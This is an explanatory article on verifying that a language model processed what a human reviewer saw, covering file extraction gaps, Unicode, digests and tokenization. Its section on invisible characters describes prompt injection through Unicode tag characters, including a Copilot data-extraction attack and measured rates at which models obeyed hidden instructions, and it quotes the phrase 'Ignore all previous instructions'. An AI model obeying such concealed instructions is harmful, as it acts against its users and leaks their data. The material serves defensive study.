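# How to verify that a model processed the same input a human reviewed

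## How a document becomes the text a model reads

When a person approves a file and a language model then summarizes it, the person and the model have usually read the file through different software. Li (2026), in *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models*, gives the example of a budget spreadsheet. One cell stores the total, 1,000,000, with a number format that ends in a comma. This is a common way to show figures in thousands, and it makes Excel display the value divided by one thousand. A manager opens the file, sees $1,000 and approves the budget. A colleague then uploads the same file to an AI assistant, whose software ignores the format and passes the stored value to the model, so the summary describes a budget of $1,000,000.

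The difference arose because two programs read the same file by different rules. Nobody changed the file between the approval and the summary, and it contains no hidden instruction to the model. Such cases can arise in ordinary office work. According to a figure Li cites, 40% of US workers who use chatbots on the job have had them summarize information from documents.

The *human view* is what the reviewer's software displays by default, including the reading order. For Office files, Li takes this to mean print layout in Word, the sheet view in Excel and the slide show in PowerPoint, assuming that ordinary reviewers do not reveal hidden text or inspect a file's markup. The *processed input* is the complete sequence of tokens (units of text, each represented by a number) that the model receives, including any that the application or the provider adds. Verifying that a model processed what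 a human reviewed means establishing how the human view and the processed input relate.

### Stored bytes, code points and the displayed page

Suppose someone types "Pay £5" into a Word document and saves it. The saved file is a ZIP archive of smaller files, called parts, written in XML, a markup language. Li describes how this format, Office Open XML, stores the body text in one part and comments, footnotes, headers and styles in others. In the unpacked body part, the message has six characters, counting the space, but takes up seven bytes, because UTF-8, a standard way of writing text as bytes, uses two bytes for the pound sign and one for each of the other characters.

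To read the message, a program first decodes those bytes into code points. A code point is the number that Unicode, the common standard for digital text, assigns to a character, such as 80 for the capital P or 163 for the pound sign. Unicode has room for 1,114,112 code points. The Unicode Consortium's *General Structure*, the chapter on the standard's design, distinguishes a character from a glyph, which is the shape shown on screen or paper. Unicode leaves the choice of glyphs to font makers, and a font and its rendering software can map characters to glyphs in any way.

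From this point, the document is processed differently for the reviewer and the model. For the reviewer, Word finds a glyph for each code point, applies the size, position and visibility settings recorded elsewhere in the archive, and draws the page.

Drawing the page discards information about which characters it contains. In most fonts the Latin, Cyrillic and Greek letters "o" look alike, although each has its own code point. Some code points ordinarily have no visible glyph. In *Make sequences with multiple variation selectors in a row formally non-conformant*, a proposal to the committee that maintains Unicode, Freytag, Davis and Scherer (2026) warn that misplaced characters of this type can hide information from users. A reviewer who reads "Pay £5" in Word sees only the shapes on the screen and has to infer the characters behind them.

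### Extraction, chat template and tokens

The model's branch starts with an extractor, the software that turns a file such as a PDF or spreadsheet into text for a model. Li divides its work into three steps. *Selection* determines which parts of the archive the extractor reads and which text it treats as visible, so the extractor may drop a footnote or include a paragraph that Word hides. *Interpretation* determines whether it applies display rules such as number formats. The budget changed from $1,000 to $1,000,000 at this step. *Serialization* turns the content of a two-dimensional page into one sequence of text. The format gives each text box on a slide a position but defines no reading order, so every extractor has to impose one. "Pay £5", a single visible line in the body of a document, should come through all three steps intact.

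PDF files separate the two branches even more sharply. *What Users See Is Not What Models Read* (Liu and Ming, 2026) explains that a PDF page consists of drawing commands that refer to characters by codes internal to a font. A viewer draws the font's outline for each code. A text extractor ignores the outlines and looks for an optional table that translates the codes into Unicode. If the file has no such table, the extractor tries to infer the characters from the names of the glyphs, and if that fails too, it treats the raw code as a code point. The PDF standard does not require the outline and the table entry to agree. Its designers introduced the table for search and accessibility, before anyone fed PDFs to language models, so Liu and Ming see no defect in the standard itself. The problem comes from document pipelines that assume the outline and the table entry always agree.

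An application can avoid text extraction by rendering each page as an image and giving it to a model that accepts images. The model's input is then closer to what a human sees, but Li estimates that text extraction is roughly 100 times cheaper and describes it as the dominant approach.

The extracted text is then combined with the rest of the conversation. *Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, the company behind a widely used library for running models, explains how. An application stores a conversation as a list of messages, each with content and a role: "system" for standing directions, "user" for the person, or "assistant" for the model. A chat template turns this list into one continuous text, with markers that show where messages begin and end. Templates differ between models, and the guide gives an example of two chat models built on the same base model that use different markers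 for the same conversation. A template can also add a marker at the end to open the assistant's turn, because without one some models continue the user's message instead of answering it.

Software also adds other material at this stage. OpenAI supplies a renderer that combines the conversation with settings, a date, instructions and tool descriptions. In vLLM, a program for serving models, *harmony_utils* builds a standard prefix for each request. By this point, "Pay £5" may be a few characters in the middle of several pages of text.

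Finally, the tokenizer cuts the assembled text into tokens and replaces each one with its number. "Pay £5" might become three or four numbers, depending on the model's vocabulary. The resulting sequence has no fonts, pages or spreadsheet cells. Hugging Face's guide stresses that a chat model continues a sequence of tokens, whatever its interface looks like.

Liu and Ming note that applications do not ordinarily show users the extracted text beside the page, so a reviewer normally does not see what the model reads. The reviewer also cannot work it out from the model's name, because the text depends mainly on the software around the model. A web chat product and an API that offer the same model can extract different text from the same PDF.

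### Digests, signatures and commitments

Several of the methods for checking inputs rest on three tools from cryptography. All three operate on exact sequences of bytes.

A *digest* is the short, fixed-length output of a cryptographic hash function, which accepts data of any length. Dang (2012), in *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes using digests to detect whether a message has changed since its digest was computed. The digests below, written in base 16, are the outputs of SHA-224, one of the functions in that standard, for two sentences that differ only by a full stop.

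```
The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog
730e109bd7a8a32b1cb9d9a09aa2325d2430587ddbc0c38bad911525

The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog.
619cba8e8e05826e9b8c519c0a5c68f4fb653e8a3d8aa04bb2c8cd4c
```

The added character flips 111 of the 224 bits, about as many as would differ between two random digests. Some different messages must share a digest, because the number of possible messages is unlimited and the number of digests is finite. NIST calls its hash functions secure because it is computationally infeasible to find two such messages, or to find a message that matches a given digest. In practice, a digest therefore identifies one exact sequence of bytes.

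If the manager and the colleague each compute the digest of the budget file and get the same result, they have the same file, which rules out a swap between approval and upload. Comparing digests can't detect the difference between the $1,000 and $1,000,000 readings, because both come from identical bytes. A bare digest also doesn't identify who computed it, so someone who can replace both the file and the digest stored next to it can make the new pair match.

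A *digital signature* deals with this second weakness. The signer holds two related keys, a private key that stays secret and a public key that anyone may have. In the usual procedure, described in NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), the signer's software computes a digest of the data and feeds it, with the private key, into a signing algorithm. Anyone with the data, the signature and the public key can then check the signature. According to NIST's overview page *Digital Signatures*, a successful check gives assurance that the claimed signer signed the information and that nobody modified it afterwards. The signer also cannot easily deny the signature later, which makes it useful as evidence for a third party.

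These assurances depend on the private key staying secret, because anyone who copies it can sign as its owner. The signature also covers the file's bytes rather than what the screen displays. If the manager reads $1,000 on the screen and signs the budget file, but the cell stores 1,000,000, the signature covers the stored value.

A *commitment* is a published value that fixes data in advance, so that others can detect a later substitution. A party chooses the data and publishes the commitment, then later reveals the data so that anyone can check that it matches the commitment.

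A digest can serve as a simple commitment, because nobody can feasibly find different data with the same digest. But it hides short messages badly. An outsider who suspects that the message is "Pay £5" or "Pay £6" can compute both digests and see which one matches. To prevent this, the committing party can add a long random value to the message before hashing and disclose that value when revealing the message.

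A commitment shows only that the data have not changed since it was published. If a company commits to a false record on Monday and reveals the same record on Friday, the check will still succeed.

### Who could cause a mismatch

Four parties can make the processed input differ from what the reviewer approved, and each method of assurance answers distrust of a different one.

The input's author is the first person who can mislead the model. The attacker Li describes controls only the file, not the extractor, the model or the application. The file is valid, opens normally and can arrive as an email attachment or a template from a public website. It may contain none of the malicious code or instructions that malware scanners and similar detectors look for. An author can also mislead a model without ill intent, as when an accountant prefers to show figures in thousands. Filtering, in which a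 program removes, rewrites or rejects listed kinds of suspicious content, is a defense for people who distrust the author but trust the software that handles the file afterwards.

The application developer chooses the extractor and assembles the prompt, and often causes a mismatch by mistake. A developer who picks a library that returns stored values determines how the application will read every budget, perhaps without realizing it. Hugging Face's guide warns of a smaller mistake: some tokenizers add start and end markers that the chat template has already inserted, so a careless developer sends them twice. Comparing the human view with the extracted text can expose the first error because it checks the extractor. Someone has to examine the text after the template has run to catch the second.

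The model provider, the company that runs the model, receives the request and may add its own instructions. It could in principle also shorten or replace what the customer sent, and the customer sees only the reply. People unwilling to take the provider's word can ask for hardware-based or cryptographic proof. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a processor that isolates a program from the machine's operator and can sign a statement about which software is running. A proof of inference is a cryptographic proof that a committed model produced a given output from a given input.

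Whoever keeps the log can cause a mismatch after the model has run by losing, editing or inventing entries, so an ordinary log is only as reliable as its keeper. If the keeper publishes a cryptographic commitment to each entry as it is made, outsiders can detect later edits, but they still have to trust that the original entry was accurate.

One company may fill several of these roles. The maker of a chat assistant can be the application developer, the model provider and the keeper of the logs, and its log is then weak evidence of what its own servers did. The reviewing side may also involve more than one person. Li considers the risk greatest when one person inspects the file and another acts on the model's output, because the second person has no memory of the page to compare with the summary.

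### Two separate questions

For any particular sequence of bytes, we have to check both that the reviewer saw an accurate rendering of it and that the model processed it. The first check concerns fonts, display rules, hidden content and the reviewer's attention. The second concerns the extractor, the chat template, the provider's servers and the records. The result of one check is no evidence about the other.

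In the budget case, suppose the provider proves that its model processed exactly the extracted text, which contains 1,000,000. The manager would still have approved $1,000. Now suppose she reads the extracted text and notices the larger figure. She has seen the right bytes, but she cannot tell from reading them whether the server later gave the model those bytes or different ones.

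## What it means for two inputs to be the same

Each of these checks compares two inputs, and the result depends on what they must share to count as the same. People can compare inputs at five levels.

| Level | Two inputs are the same if |
|---|---|
| Bytes | every byte matches, in the same order |
| Normalized text | their characters match after normalization, which rewrites equivalent character sequences in one standard form |
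| Displayed appearance | a reader cannot see any difference between them on the screen |
| Material claims | they give the same answers to the questions that matter for the task |
| Tokens | the model receives the same numbers in the same order |

A match at any of the first three levels does not guarantee a match at the others. Matching bytes come closest to guaranteeing it, because a deterministic program always produces the same result from the same bytes. But the reviewer and the model rely on different programs, and even for plain text those programs must use the same encoding. For example, the bytes C3 A9 (in hexadecimal) represent "é" in UTF-8 but the two characters "Ã©" in Latin-1, an older encoding.

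### Two ways to write é

Unicode can also represent é as the plain letter "e" followed by a combining accent, a code point that attaches to the letter before it. UTF-8 stores this pair as the bytes 65 CC 81. A font that handles accents correctly draws the same é either way, so a reader can't tell the two versions apart. A hash function works on the bytes, so it gives the two versions different digests.

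The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026), an annex to the Unicode Standard, defines such sequences as canonically equivalent. They represent the same abstract character and should look and behave alike when software displays them correctly. To normalize a text, a program first breaks every character into its parts, so the single é becomes "e" plus the accent. It then puts combining marks into a fixed order, because a letter with one mark above and another below can be stored with either mark first. The result is Normalization Form D. For Form C, the program then recombines letters and marks wherever Unicode has a suitable combined character. Both versions of é become 65 CC 81 in Form D and C3 A9 in Form C, so their digests match when both are in the same form.

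Both sides have to use the same normalization form and apply it at the right moment. Joining two normalized strings can produce a string that isn't normalized, for instance when one ends in "e" and the next begins with a combining accent. An application that normalizes a document and then inserts it into a longer prompt may therefore need to normalize the full prompt.

Normalization does not merge lookalike letters from different alphabets, so two words can look identical and still fail the comparison. Two stronger forms, KC and KD, merge characters that a reader can easily tell apart, such as superscript and ordinary digits. For example, they turn "$10⁹" (a billion dollars) into "$109". The Unicode Consortium warns against applying them blindly to arbitrary text, because they can remove distinctions that affect the meaning.

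Two documents can also contain the same characters but make different claims. If an editor crosses out "approved" in Word, the program records the strikethrough as formatting and leaves the characters unchanged, so a comparison of the text shows no difference.

### One spreadsheet, two totals

In the budget spreadsheet, the file's bytes differ from everything that people and programs derive from them. Cell B9, which stores the total, has a style number that points to the thousands format in another part of the archive. Excel applies that format, so the manager sees $1,000.

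The colleague's assistant may use markitdown, a Microsoft tool that converts files into text for language models. Markitdown returns the cell's value without applying the format, so the model receives 1,000,000. Li ran a cell with this format through seven spreadsheet extractors. Six, including markitdown, returned 1,000,000, and only Apache Tika applied the format and returned $1,000.

Li also tested whether models would detect the problem. Three current models received only the text that markitdown had extracted from a file with this mismatch, along with a question about the total due. All of them answered 1,000,000 in each of ten trials. When Li gave them text from a control file that stored the displayed total, they answered $1,000 every time. One model, Claude Opus 5.5, checked the total against the individual items, but this could not expose the error because the extractor had also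 ignored the format on those items, so they added up to the wrong total.

Comparing the extracted total with the stored one would also show a match, since both are 1,000,000. Only comparing it with the displayed page would reveal the difference.

An extractor that changes a number can also change the meaning of text it copied perfectly. Suppose the sheet has a visible heading, "in thousands of dollars". The manager reads 1,000 under that heading and correctly understands that the budget is $1 million. The model receives 1,000,000 under the same heading and could reasonably conclude that the budget is $1 billion.

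### The argument from equal digests

A company might try to prove that the model read the approved budget by comparing the file's digest at approval with its digest at upload. The argument would go like this:

1. The file that the manager opened and the file that the colleague uploaded have the same digest.
2. Files with the same digest have the same bytes.
3. The manager's screen and the model's input both came from those bytes.
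4. Inputs that come from the same bytes are the same.
5. Therefore, the model processed what the manager reviewed.

Anyone with access to both files can check that their digests match. With a secure hash function, matching digests mean in practice that the files contain the same bytes. Showing that the model's input came from the uploaded bytes requires separate evidence, because an application could cut the file short or read an older copy, and a digest taken at upload would not reveal it.

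In the budget case, however, the first three premises are true and the conclusion is still false. The fourth premise is wrong because the same bytes don't always produce the same input. Excel turned the file into a page, markitdown turned it into text, and they followed different rules. If the bytes are equal, we can expect Excel to show the manager's total again on a second opening, or markitdown to extract the same text again, but we have no reason to expect Excel's output to match markitdown's.

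Coding agents, which write and run their own scripts to inspect files, choose their tools anew in each run. Li found that such an agent could process the same document differently from one trial to the next.

The company could hash the extracted text instead of the file, because the text is much closer to the model's input. But the manager approved a page in Excel, so the company would also have to show that the extracted text agrees with that page, or ask her to review the text itself.

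Digests can also differ when nothing important has changed. If one copy of a report encodes é as a single character and another encodes it as e plus a combining accent, their digests differ although every reader sees the same words. A failed match shows that the bytes differ, but someone still has to check whether the difference matters.

### Two formal definitions

Li has defined what it means for a model's text to agree with a page, as have Liu and Ming. Li compares the content of E(f), the text that an application derives from a file f, with that of H_R(f), what a human sees when the program R displays f. Any difference between the two is an extraction divergence. Li counts a divergence as an attack only if it changes the answer to a task involving the document, such as a request for the total.

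Liu and Ming compare claims. For a document D and an extractor e, they write V(D) for the set of claims that a human can see and X_e(D) for the set of claims in the extracted text. They then require two properties:

- *Soundness*: X_e(D) contains no material claim that is absent from V(D) or contradicts it.
- *Completeness*: X_e(D) omits no claim in V(D) whose absence would change the outcome of a later task.

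A claim is material if adding, removing or contradicting it would change the facts that a correct summary should contain or the correct answer to a question. The budget's extracted text violates both soundness and completeness, because it contains a false total and lacks the visible one. If the extractor had copied the total correctly but added a line from a hidden row, the text would violate only soundness. If it had instead dropped a visible footnote saying "subject to board approval", the text would violate only completeness.

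The two definitions suit different purposes. Content can be compared without knowing what the user will ask, but the comparison also flags harmless differences such as a missing space. The claims test ignores these, but someone has to decide in advance which questions count. If a user only wants to know which department the budget belongs to, the wrong total is immaterial and the extraction passes. A company that stores the same text for later use can't rely on that result, because the next user may ask for the total. A reviewer who approves a text for general use can't know the later questions, so it is safer to treat every difference in numbers, names and conditions as material.

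Liu and Ming apply the same two properties to the model's answer. This tests more than the extractor, because an answer can contain a false claim even when the extractor worked correctly. So a bad answer alone doesn't show whether the model received the wrong text or misused the right text.

### Why the human view depends on the program

H_R(f) includes R because different programs can display the same file differently. Li rendered documents with two independently developed programs, LibreOffice and Apple's Quick Look, and found that one misreads the number format in the budget. A manager who opened the file in that program could see a different total from a colleague using Excel, even if neither had changed any settings.

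Layout can also change the meaning. Li describes a Word paragraph that reads "the contract is valid", with the word "not" in a floating text box. If the program places the box between "is" and "valid", the reader sees "the contract is not valid". The file does not fully determine where the box appears, so the sentence on the page can depend on the program that draws it, and no extractor could match what every reader sees. A record of the manager's approval should therefore state which file she opened, in which program, and in which view.

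### Content that only some readers see

*Alternative text* is a written description that an author attaches to an image so that a screen reader can read it aloud. Li labels it invisible, but only with respect to the default view, which omits it. A blind reviewer hears the description instead of seeing the image, so for her, an extractor reproduces the human view only if it includes the description.

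The claims test can help to decide which descriptions to accept. An accurate description of a visible chart makes only claims that a sighted reviewer could find on the page. But if the company's logo carries the description "budget approved by the board", the extracted text gains a material claim that the page lacks. A similar PDF feature, ActualText, gives software a replacement for a stretch of text on the page. Liu and Ming say applications should determine which differences between the displayed and extracted versions are legitimate and block changes that nobody has audited.

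*Speaker notes* are harder to judge, because they often contain claims that appear on no slide. Li's default view for PowerPoint is the slide show, which leaves them out. By that standard, a model that reads the notes has read something the reviewer did not see. But someone who asks an assistant to turn a presentation into a script will want the notes included. The right choice depends on the review. If the manager looked only at the slides, the application should leave out the notes or ask her to read them too.

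*Encoded text* can pass a comparison even though the reviewer doesn't understand it. Suppose the budget contains the visible line "MTAwMDAwMA==", which is 1000000 in Base64, a common way to write data using letters, digits and a few symbols. The manager sees every character that the model receives, so E(f) and H_R(f) agree. Liu and Ming's test is ambiguous here, because "claims a human can see" could mean the claims written on the page or the claims a reader can understand. Under the second meaning, the model has received a figure that the manager has not. The same problem arises when a document contains a paragraph in a language the reviewer doesn't know.

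### One text, many token sequences

Li's E(f) and Liu and Ming's X_e(D) both describe text before it reaches the tokenizer. But different token sequences can produce the same text, so *The Foundations of Tokenization* (2024) calls the function from tokens back to text noninjective. For example, if a vocabulary has a token for every group of one, two or three digits, there are 44 ways to split 1000000 into tokens.

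The same text can be split into tokens in different ways. A tokenizer normally produces one of these splits by a fixed rule, and that split is called the canonical tokenization. The tokenizer of Llama 3.1, a model from Meta, groups digits in threes from the left, so it splits 1000000 into 100, 000 and 0. In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) grouped the digits from the right instead, giving 1, 000 and 000, as people do with commas. They gave the model 1,000 addition and subtraction problems with ten-digit numbers. Its accuracy was 36.5% with the normal split and 70.2% with the right-to-left split. The text of the problems was the same both times, so its digest would have been too.

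*Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (Ghosh and Jyothi, 2026) defines tokenization invariance, a property that would make such differences harmless. Let T(x) be the set of all token sequences that decode to the string x, and let f(t) now be the model's output for the token sequence t. The model is tokenization-invariant if f(t₁) ≈ f(t₂) for any two sequences t₁ and t₂ in T(x), in which case its behavior would depend only on the text.

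Current models have this property only in part. On 20 benchmarks, Zheng and colleagues replaced the canonical tokens with randomly chosen splits of the same text. The three models they tested kept an average of 93.4%, 87.7% (Llama 3.1) and 73.1% of their normal performance. Ghosh and Jyothi tested the same Llama model in 27 languages and measured an average relative drop of 23.7%, about twice the loss Zheng and colleagues found, though on different tasks. The other two models in their study dropped by 11.4% and 9.9%. Performance fell more in languages whose words the tokenizer normally breaks into more pieces.

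An ordinary user who submits the same text to the same model and tokenizer will get the same tokens, so these experiments describe unusual conditions. But Ghosh and Jyothi point out that developers sometimes shrink or replace a tokenizer after training the model, which changes how it splits familiar text. They also cite work in which attackers chose unusual splits to get around a model's safety training. A record of the text alone would not reveal either change. To establish exactly what the model processed, the record also has to identify the tokenizer or include the tokens.

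### A model without its tokenizer

These alternative splits all preserve the text, but *KinyaMed* (Bayizere, 2026) describes a case in which the tokenizer lost it. The model was an experimental classifier that sorts patients' messages written in Kinyarwanda, the main language of Rwanda, by medical urgency. Bayizere used it only for auditing, and no patient relied on it.

At one point, the model's folder was missing its tokenizer. The loading software raised no error and supplied a substitute with a vocabulary of five tokens instead of the roughly 250,000 the model was built for. The substitute turned every word into the same "unknown" token, so the model gave the answer it would give with no information about the patient. The output looked normal because the probabilities were well formed, repeated runs gave identical predictions, and the labels were in the right order. Bayizere first concluded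 that the model had collapsed into always choosing one class, and found the real cause only after the results contradicted an earlier record.

A reviewer could have compared the message on the screen with the text sent to the model and found a perfect match. The extraction would have been faithful under both formal definitions, because the loss happened after extraction. Bayizere's test program now measures vocabulary size and the share of unknown tokens, and stops with an error if they look wrong. Another check is to decode the tokens and compare the result with the original text. With the substitute tokenizer, the decoded message would have contained no readable words.

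The same classifier also accepts at most 96 tokens, so it never receives the end of a longer message. Here too, a reviewer can see the loss only by examining the tokens. Bayizere remarks that a model can't be said to have read a sentence if it never receives the end, but had not measured how often this happens.

Capitalizing a message can change a model's output even though the message is the same to the patient. When Bayizere capitalized 200 sample messages, the predicted urgency changed for 31.5% of them. The samples came from only nine distinct sentences, so this figure is weak evidence about other messages. The tokenizer may treat capital and small letters differently, in which case the model received a different input each time. The two versions make the same material claims but differ in their bytes, their appearance and possibly their tokens.

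### Identity, provenance, truth and comprehension

Suppose the developer fixes the budget application by switching to an extractor that applies number formats. The manager and the model now both receive a total of $1,000, so their inputs are identical on that figure. This doesn't establish that the file is genuine, that the total is correct, or that either of them understood it.

*Provenance* is the record of where an input came from and what was done to it. If an impostor emailed the spreadsheet, the manager and the model could read the same forged total. Even if the company could trace the file from its own accountant to the model without a gap, the extractor could have ignored the number format. A signature strengthens the evidence of a file's origin, but signing the file is not enough to sign what the reviewer saw on the screen. A provenance record that identifies the extractor can also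 help explain a mismatch.

*Truth* concerns the world outside the document. The accountant may have typed in a real budget of a million dollars and displayed it in thousands, but forgotten to add a heading saying so. Then the original extractor gave the model the correct amount, and the manager approved a misleading page. Switching to the new extractor would make the model repeat her mistake. Li judges the models' answers against the human view, which is the right standard for checking whether an approval covers what the model read. Someone has to ask the accountant to find out what the department can spend.

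*Comprehension* is what a reader understands of an input after receiving it. The manager may approve a page without reading the footnotes, or read a line of Base64 without knowing what it encodes. A model can receive a complete input and still fail to use it correctly. In the arithmetic test by Zheng and colleagues, Llama 3.1 received every digit in its usual grouping but got almost two thirds of the answers wrong.

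## Where the reviewed and the processed input differ

A model's input can contain something the reviewer never saw, lack something the reviewer saw, or have the same material with a different value or in a different order. Researchers have measured all three kinds of mismatch in widely used software.

Most of the measurements for documents come from two studies that planted known text in test files and looked for it in the output. Li put a unique string in each place where an Office file can hold text, then ran ten widely used open-source extractors on the files. An extractor departed from the human view if it included a string the reviewer could not see, such as one in a hidden row, or dropped a string that was visible on the page. Li counted 31 places, or *channels*, where at least one extractor did this, of which 19 were hidden and 12 were visible. Each of the ten extractors did it in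 at least one channel.

Liu and Ming built one-page PDFs to examine ways the drawn page and the extracted text can disagree. They confirmed 25 such ways, which they call extraction gaps, and tested them on 16 PDF programs. Every gap affected at least one program, and every program had at least nine gaps.

### Invisible characters

Some Unicode characters exist only to control how nearby text appears. For example, a zero-width joiner connects neighboring letters in some scripts, and a soft hyphen marks where a word may break at the end of a line. The Unicode Consortium calls these characters default ignorable code points because they have no visible glyph or width of their own. Its *Display of Unsupported Characters* says that a program that doesn't support such a character should draw nothing and leave no space for it. For an ordinary letter it doesn't support, the program should draw a placeholder,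 such as an empty box, so the reader can tell that something is there.

A tokenizer has to turn every character it receives into numbers. If the vocabulary has no token for a character, many tokenizers can use the character's individual bytes instead. An invisible character therefore usually reaches the model unless the application removes it first.

*Invisible text via Unicode tag characters*, a Language Log post from October 2024, links to a text file that normally displays as an empty pair of square brackets. Between the brackets are twelve tag characters that spell "Language Log". Tag characters belong to a Unicode block that mirrors the ordinary Latin letters, digits and punctuation. Each takes up four bytes, so the file displays two characters but contains 51 bytes, including the line break. Whether the tag characters are invisible depends on the reviewer's software. Some readers saw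 accented letters and boxes instead, because their browsers had decoded the bytes using the wrong encoding.

*Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) proposes using invisible characters to detect whether someone trained a model on a document. The document's owner marks alternating stretches of it with two linked invisible sequences, a cue and a reply. The owner later gives the model text containing the cue and looks for the reply in its output. This method works only if tokenizers keep the characters.

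According to Cisco's *Understanding and Mitigating Unicode Tag Prompt Injection*, Riley Goodside publicly demonstrated on January 11, 2024, that invisible Unicode tag characters could carry instructions to ChatGPT. *ASCII Smuggler Tool*, a post on Johann Rehberger's blog Embrace The Red, describes the demonstration, in which a short pasted text made ChatGPT generate an image that the visible words did not request. Rehberger then used hidden characters in an attack on Microsoft's Copilot that could extract a user's data. Language Log cites an August 2024 report that Microsoft had fixed the flaw. Rehberger's 2025 follow-up, *Sneaky Bits*, showed that two invisible characters are enough to encode any data, so removing only the tag characters can still leave hidden text in the input.

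Graves (2026), in *Reverse CAPTCHA*, measured how often models act on text that people can't see. Graves wrote 30 trivia questions and hid in each an instruction to give a different answer. One version encoded the instruction in tag characters, with one invisible character per letter. The other used a binary code made from two zero-width characters, with eight characters per letter. Five models answered the questions with and without a tool for running Python code, producing 8,308 graded outputs. Graves counted an output as compliant if it contained the hidden answer and not the visible one.

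| Model | Compliance without the tool | Compliance with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.9% | 71.2% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6.7% | 51.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.8% | 49.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.1% | 20.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.1% | 1.6% |

The tool made such a difference because a model could write a short program to decode the characters instead of recognizing the pattern by itself. But these averages also depend on hints. In three of the four test conditions, the system prompt told the model which hidden characters were present, and in two of those it also explained how to decode them. With neither hint nor tool, no model's compliance exceeded 1.1%. With the tool alone, compliance ranged from 0% to 11%. With the tool and a hint, Claude Opus 4 followed all the plainly worded instructions written in tag characters.

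GPT-5.2, given the tool and a hint, followed about 70% of the plainly worded instructions when they were written in the binary code but almost none when they were written in tag characters. Graves, who did not inspect the companies' tokenizers, suspects that they treat the two kinds of character differently. Rewording the hidden text to begin with "Ignore all previous instructions" lowered compliance for Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.2 but raised it for Claude Sonnet 4, from 43.7% to 59.6%.

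An attacker who controls only a document usually can't add a hint to the system prompt, though one who also writes a tool description that the application loads might be able to. The highest rates therefore show what these models can decode with help, while the unhinted rates are closer to the risk from an ordinary email or web page. Both companies have since released newer models.

A model can receive invisible text, ignore it and answer the visible question correctly, so even a compliance rate of zero would not establish that the reviewer and the model had the same input. Someone has to inspect the model's input to find out what it received.

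### Hidden text in documents

Documents can also hide ordinary letters. Text extracted from a PDF can include passages that aren't visible in a viewer, as well as characters that differ from the displayed ones. To draw a page, a viewer applies settings for the text's color, transparency, size and position. An extractor needs only the character codes and can ignore these settings, so it may return white text from a white page, text beyond the edge of the page, or text on a layer that the viewer has switched off.

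Eleven of the 25 gaps found by Liu and Ming hide text in such ways. Ten of the programs they tested can both draw a page and extract its text, so they could compare the two outputs within each program. All ten extracted completely transparent text and text too small or narrow to read. The two outputs differed for nine of the 25 gaps in Adobe Acrobat and for 22 in PDFium, the engine behind Chrome's PDF viewer. Opening a file in the same program that extracts its text therefore doesn't guarantee that the displayed and extracted text match.

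PowerPoint had ten of the 19 hidden channels in Office files. The extractor markitdown returned text from nine of the ten, including speaker notes, hidden slides, text placed outside the slide and the internal names of shapes. Spreadsheet extractors returned hidden rows and hidden sheets.

Li used this behavior to make a test document, a compliance report with a hidden statement that the company had obtained a security certification. Word's normal view does not show the statement, but in the extracted text it looks like any other sentence, so nothing in the model's input indicates that the reviewer could not see it.

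### Content only the person sees

Office extractors dropped 12 visible channels, eight of them in Word. Some extractors read only the body text and skip the parts of the file that hold headers, footers and footnotes. Two common extractors, python-docx and unstructured, each dropped six visible channels, including headers, footers, footnotes and text boxes. Several spreadsheet extractors omitted sheet names and the text in charts.

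Switching to an extractor that drops less of the visible content can add hidden content to the model's input. Of the six Word extractors, Apache Tika dropped only one visible channel, the fewest, but included three hidden ones, the most. Python-docx included just one hidden channel. An extractor that reads every part of a file without checking what Word displays will include more of both the visible and the hidden content.

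Li tests for omissions with a pump manual whose footer states a maximum safe pressure of 80 psi. An extractor that reads only the body text drops that line, but every sentence in the model's summary can still be correct. Li considers omissions harder to notice than added claims because nothing in the answer points to the missing text. A technician who reads only the summary would not notice the omission, though a reviewer who remembers the footer might.

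PDF text can also disappear during extraction. Some of Liu and Ming's test files use fonts with incomplete descriptions. Viewers can usually draw these fonts, but several extractors returned no text or stopped with an error. Liu and Ming counted these cases as availability failures, not mismatches, because the extractors had not returned false text. If a reviewer has approved the page, though, missing text is also a mismatch, and an application that treats an empty result as an empty page would hide it.

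### Another value or another order

The budget spreadsheet is an example of a changed value, because it displays $1,000 but stores 1,000,000. Excel also formats percentages, dates and figures in millions for display, so an extractor that returns stored values can misreport any of them.

Even when every word is visible, an extractor can return the text in a different order from the one a reviewer would read. To test this, Li made a slide with four text boxes in two rows, A and B above C and D, and ran five extractors on it. Only Docling returned A, B, C, D. Two extractors followed the order in which the file lists the boxes and returned C, A, D, B. The other two sorted the boxes by their exact height on the slide and returned B, A, D, C, because the right-hand box in each row sat slightly higher than the left-hand one.

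Such a change can reverse the meaning of a sentence. In another of Li's test files, three text boxes differ in height by less than a pixel, so the reviewer sees one straight line that reads "Contractor indemnifies Client", meaning the contractor must cover the client's losses. Four of the five extraction methods would return "Client indemnifies Contractor". A check that compares the words on the slide with the words in the extracted text would pass, because both contain the same three words.

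PDF pages with columns have a similar weakness. The file can list the text in any order, since each drawing command includes its own position. An extractor that follows the file's order may read down the columns of a table that a person reads across, separating a label in one column from its value in another.

An extractor can also return the wrong characters when all the text on a page is visible. Liu and Ming give an example that uses ActualText, the PDF feature that gives software replacement text. The page shows "SAFE", but an extractor that uses the replacement returns "FRAUD". Another of their files displays "ABC", but its font lacks the table that translates character codes into Unicode, so an extractor that guesses from the names of the glyphs returns "CAB". Filters that search for hidden text would not flag either file.

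In some files, hidden text changes a visible word. Word often splits a word into adjacent pieces during editing, and all six Word extractors join adjacent pieces without a space. If a hidden piece containing "un" comes right before the visible word "authorized", the model reads "unauthorized", an ordinary dictionary word with the opposite meaning.

### Images that change when software resizes them

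Applications that send page images to a model avoid text extraction, but they often shrink large images first because models limit image size and larger images cost more to process. The model then receives a smaller copy of the image the reviewer saw. Li's Office study excluded images.

If an application reduces a scanned contract from 4,000 pixels wide to 1,000, footnote letters that were 16 pixels tall become 4 pixels tall, too small to tell many of them apart. The reviewer can zoom in on the original, but the model receives only the reduced image, so its output may omit the footnote or contain guesses about what it says.

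Resizing can also make something legible that nobody would notice in the original. In this example, each block of 16 pixels becomes one pixel. If the program averages the whole block, the small copy looks much like the original. Some faster methods use only one or a few pixels from each block. When they use one, about 6% of the original's pixels determine the entire small copy, but most of what a person sees at full size comes from the other 94%.

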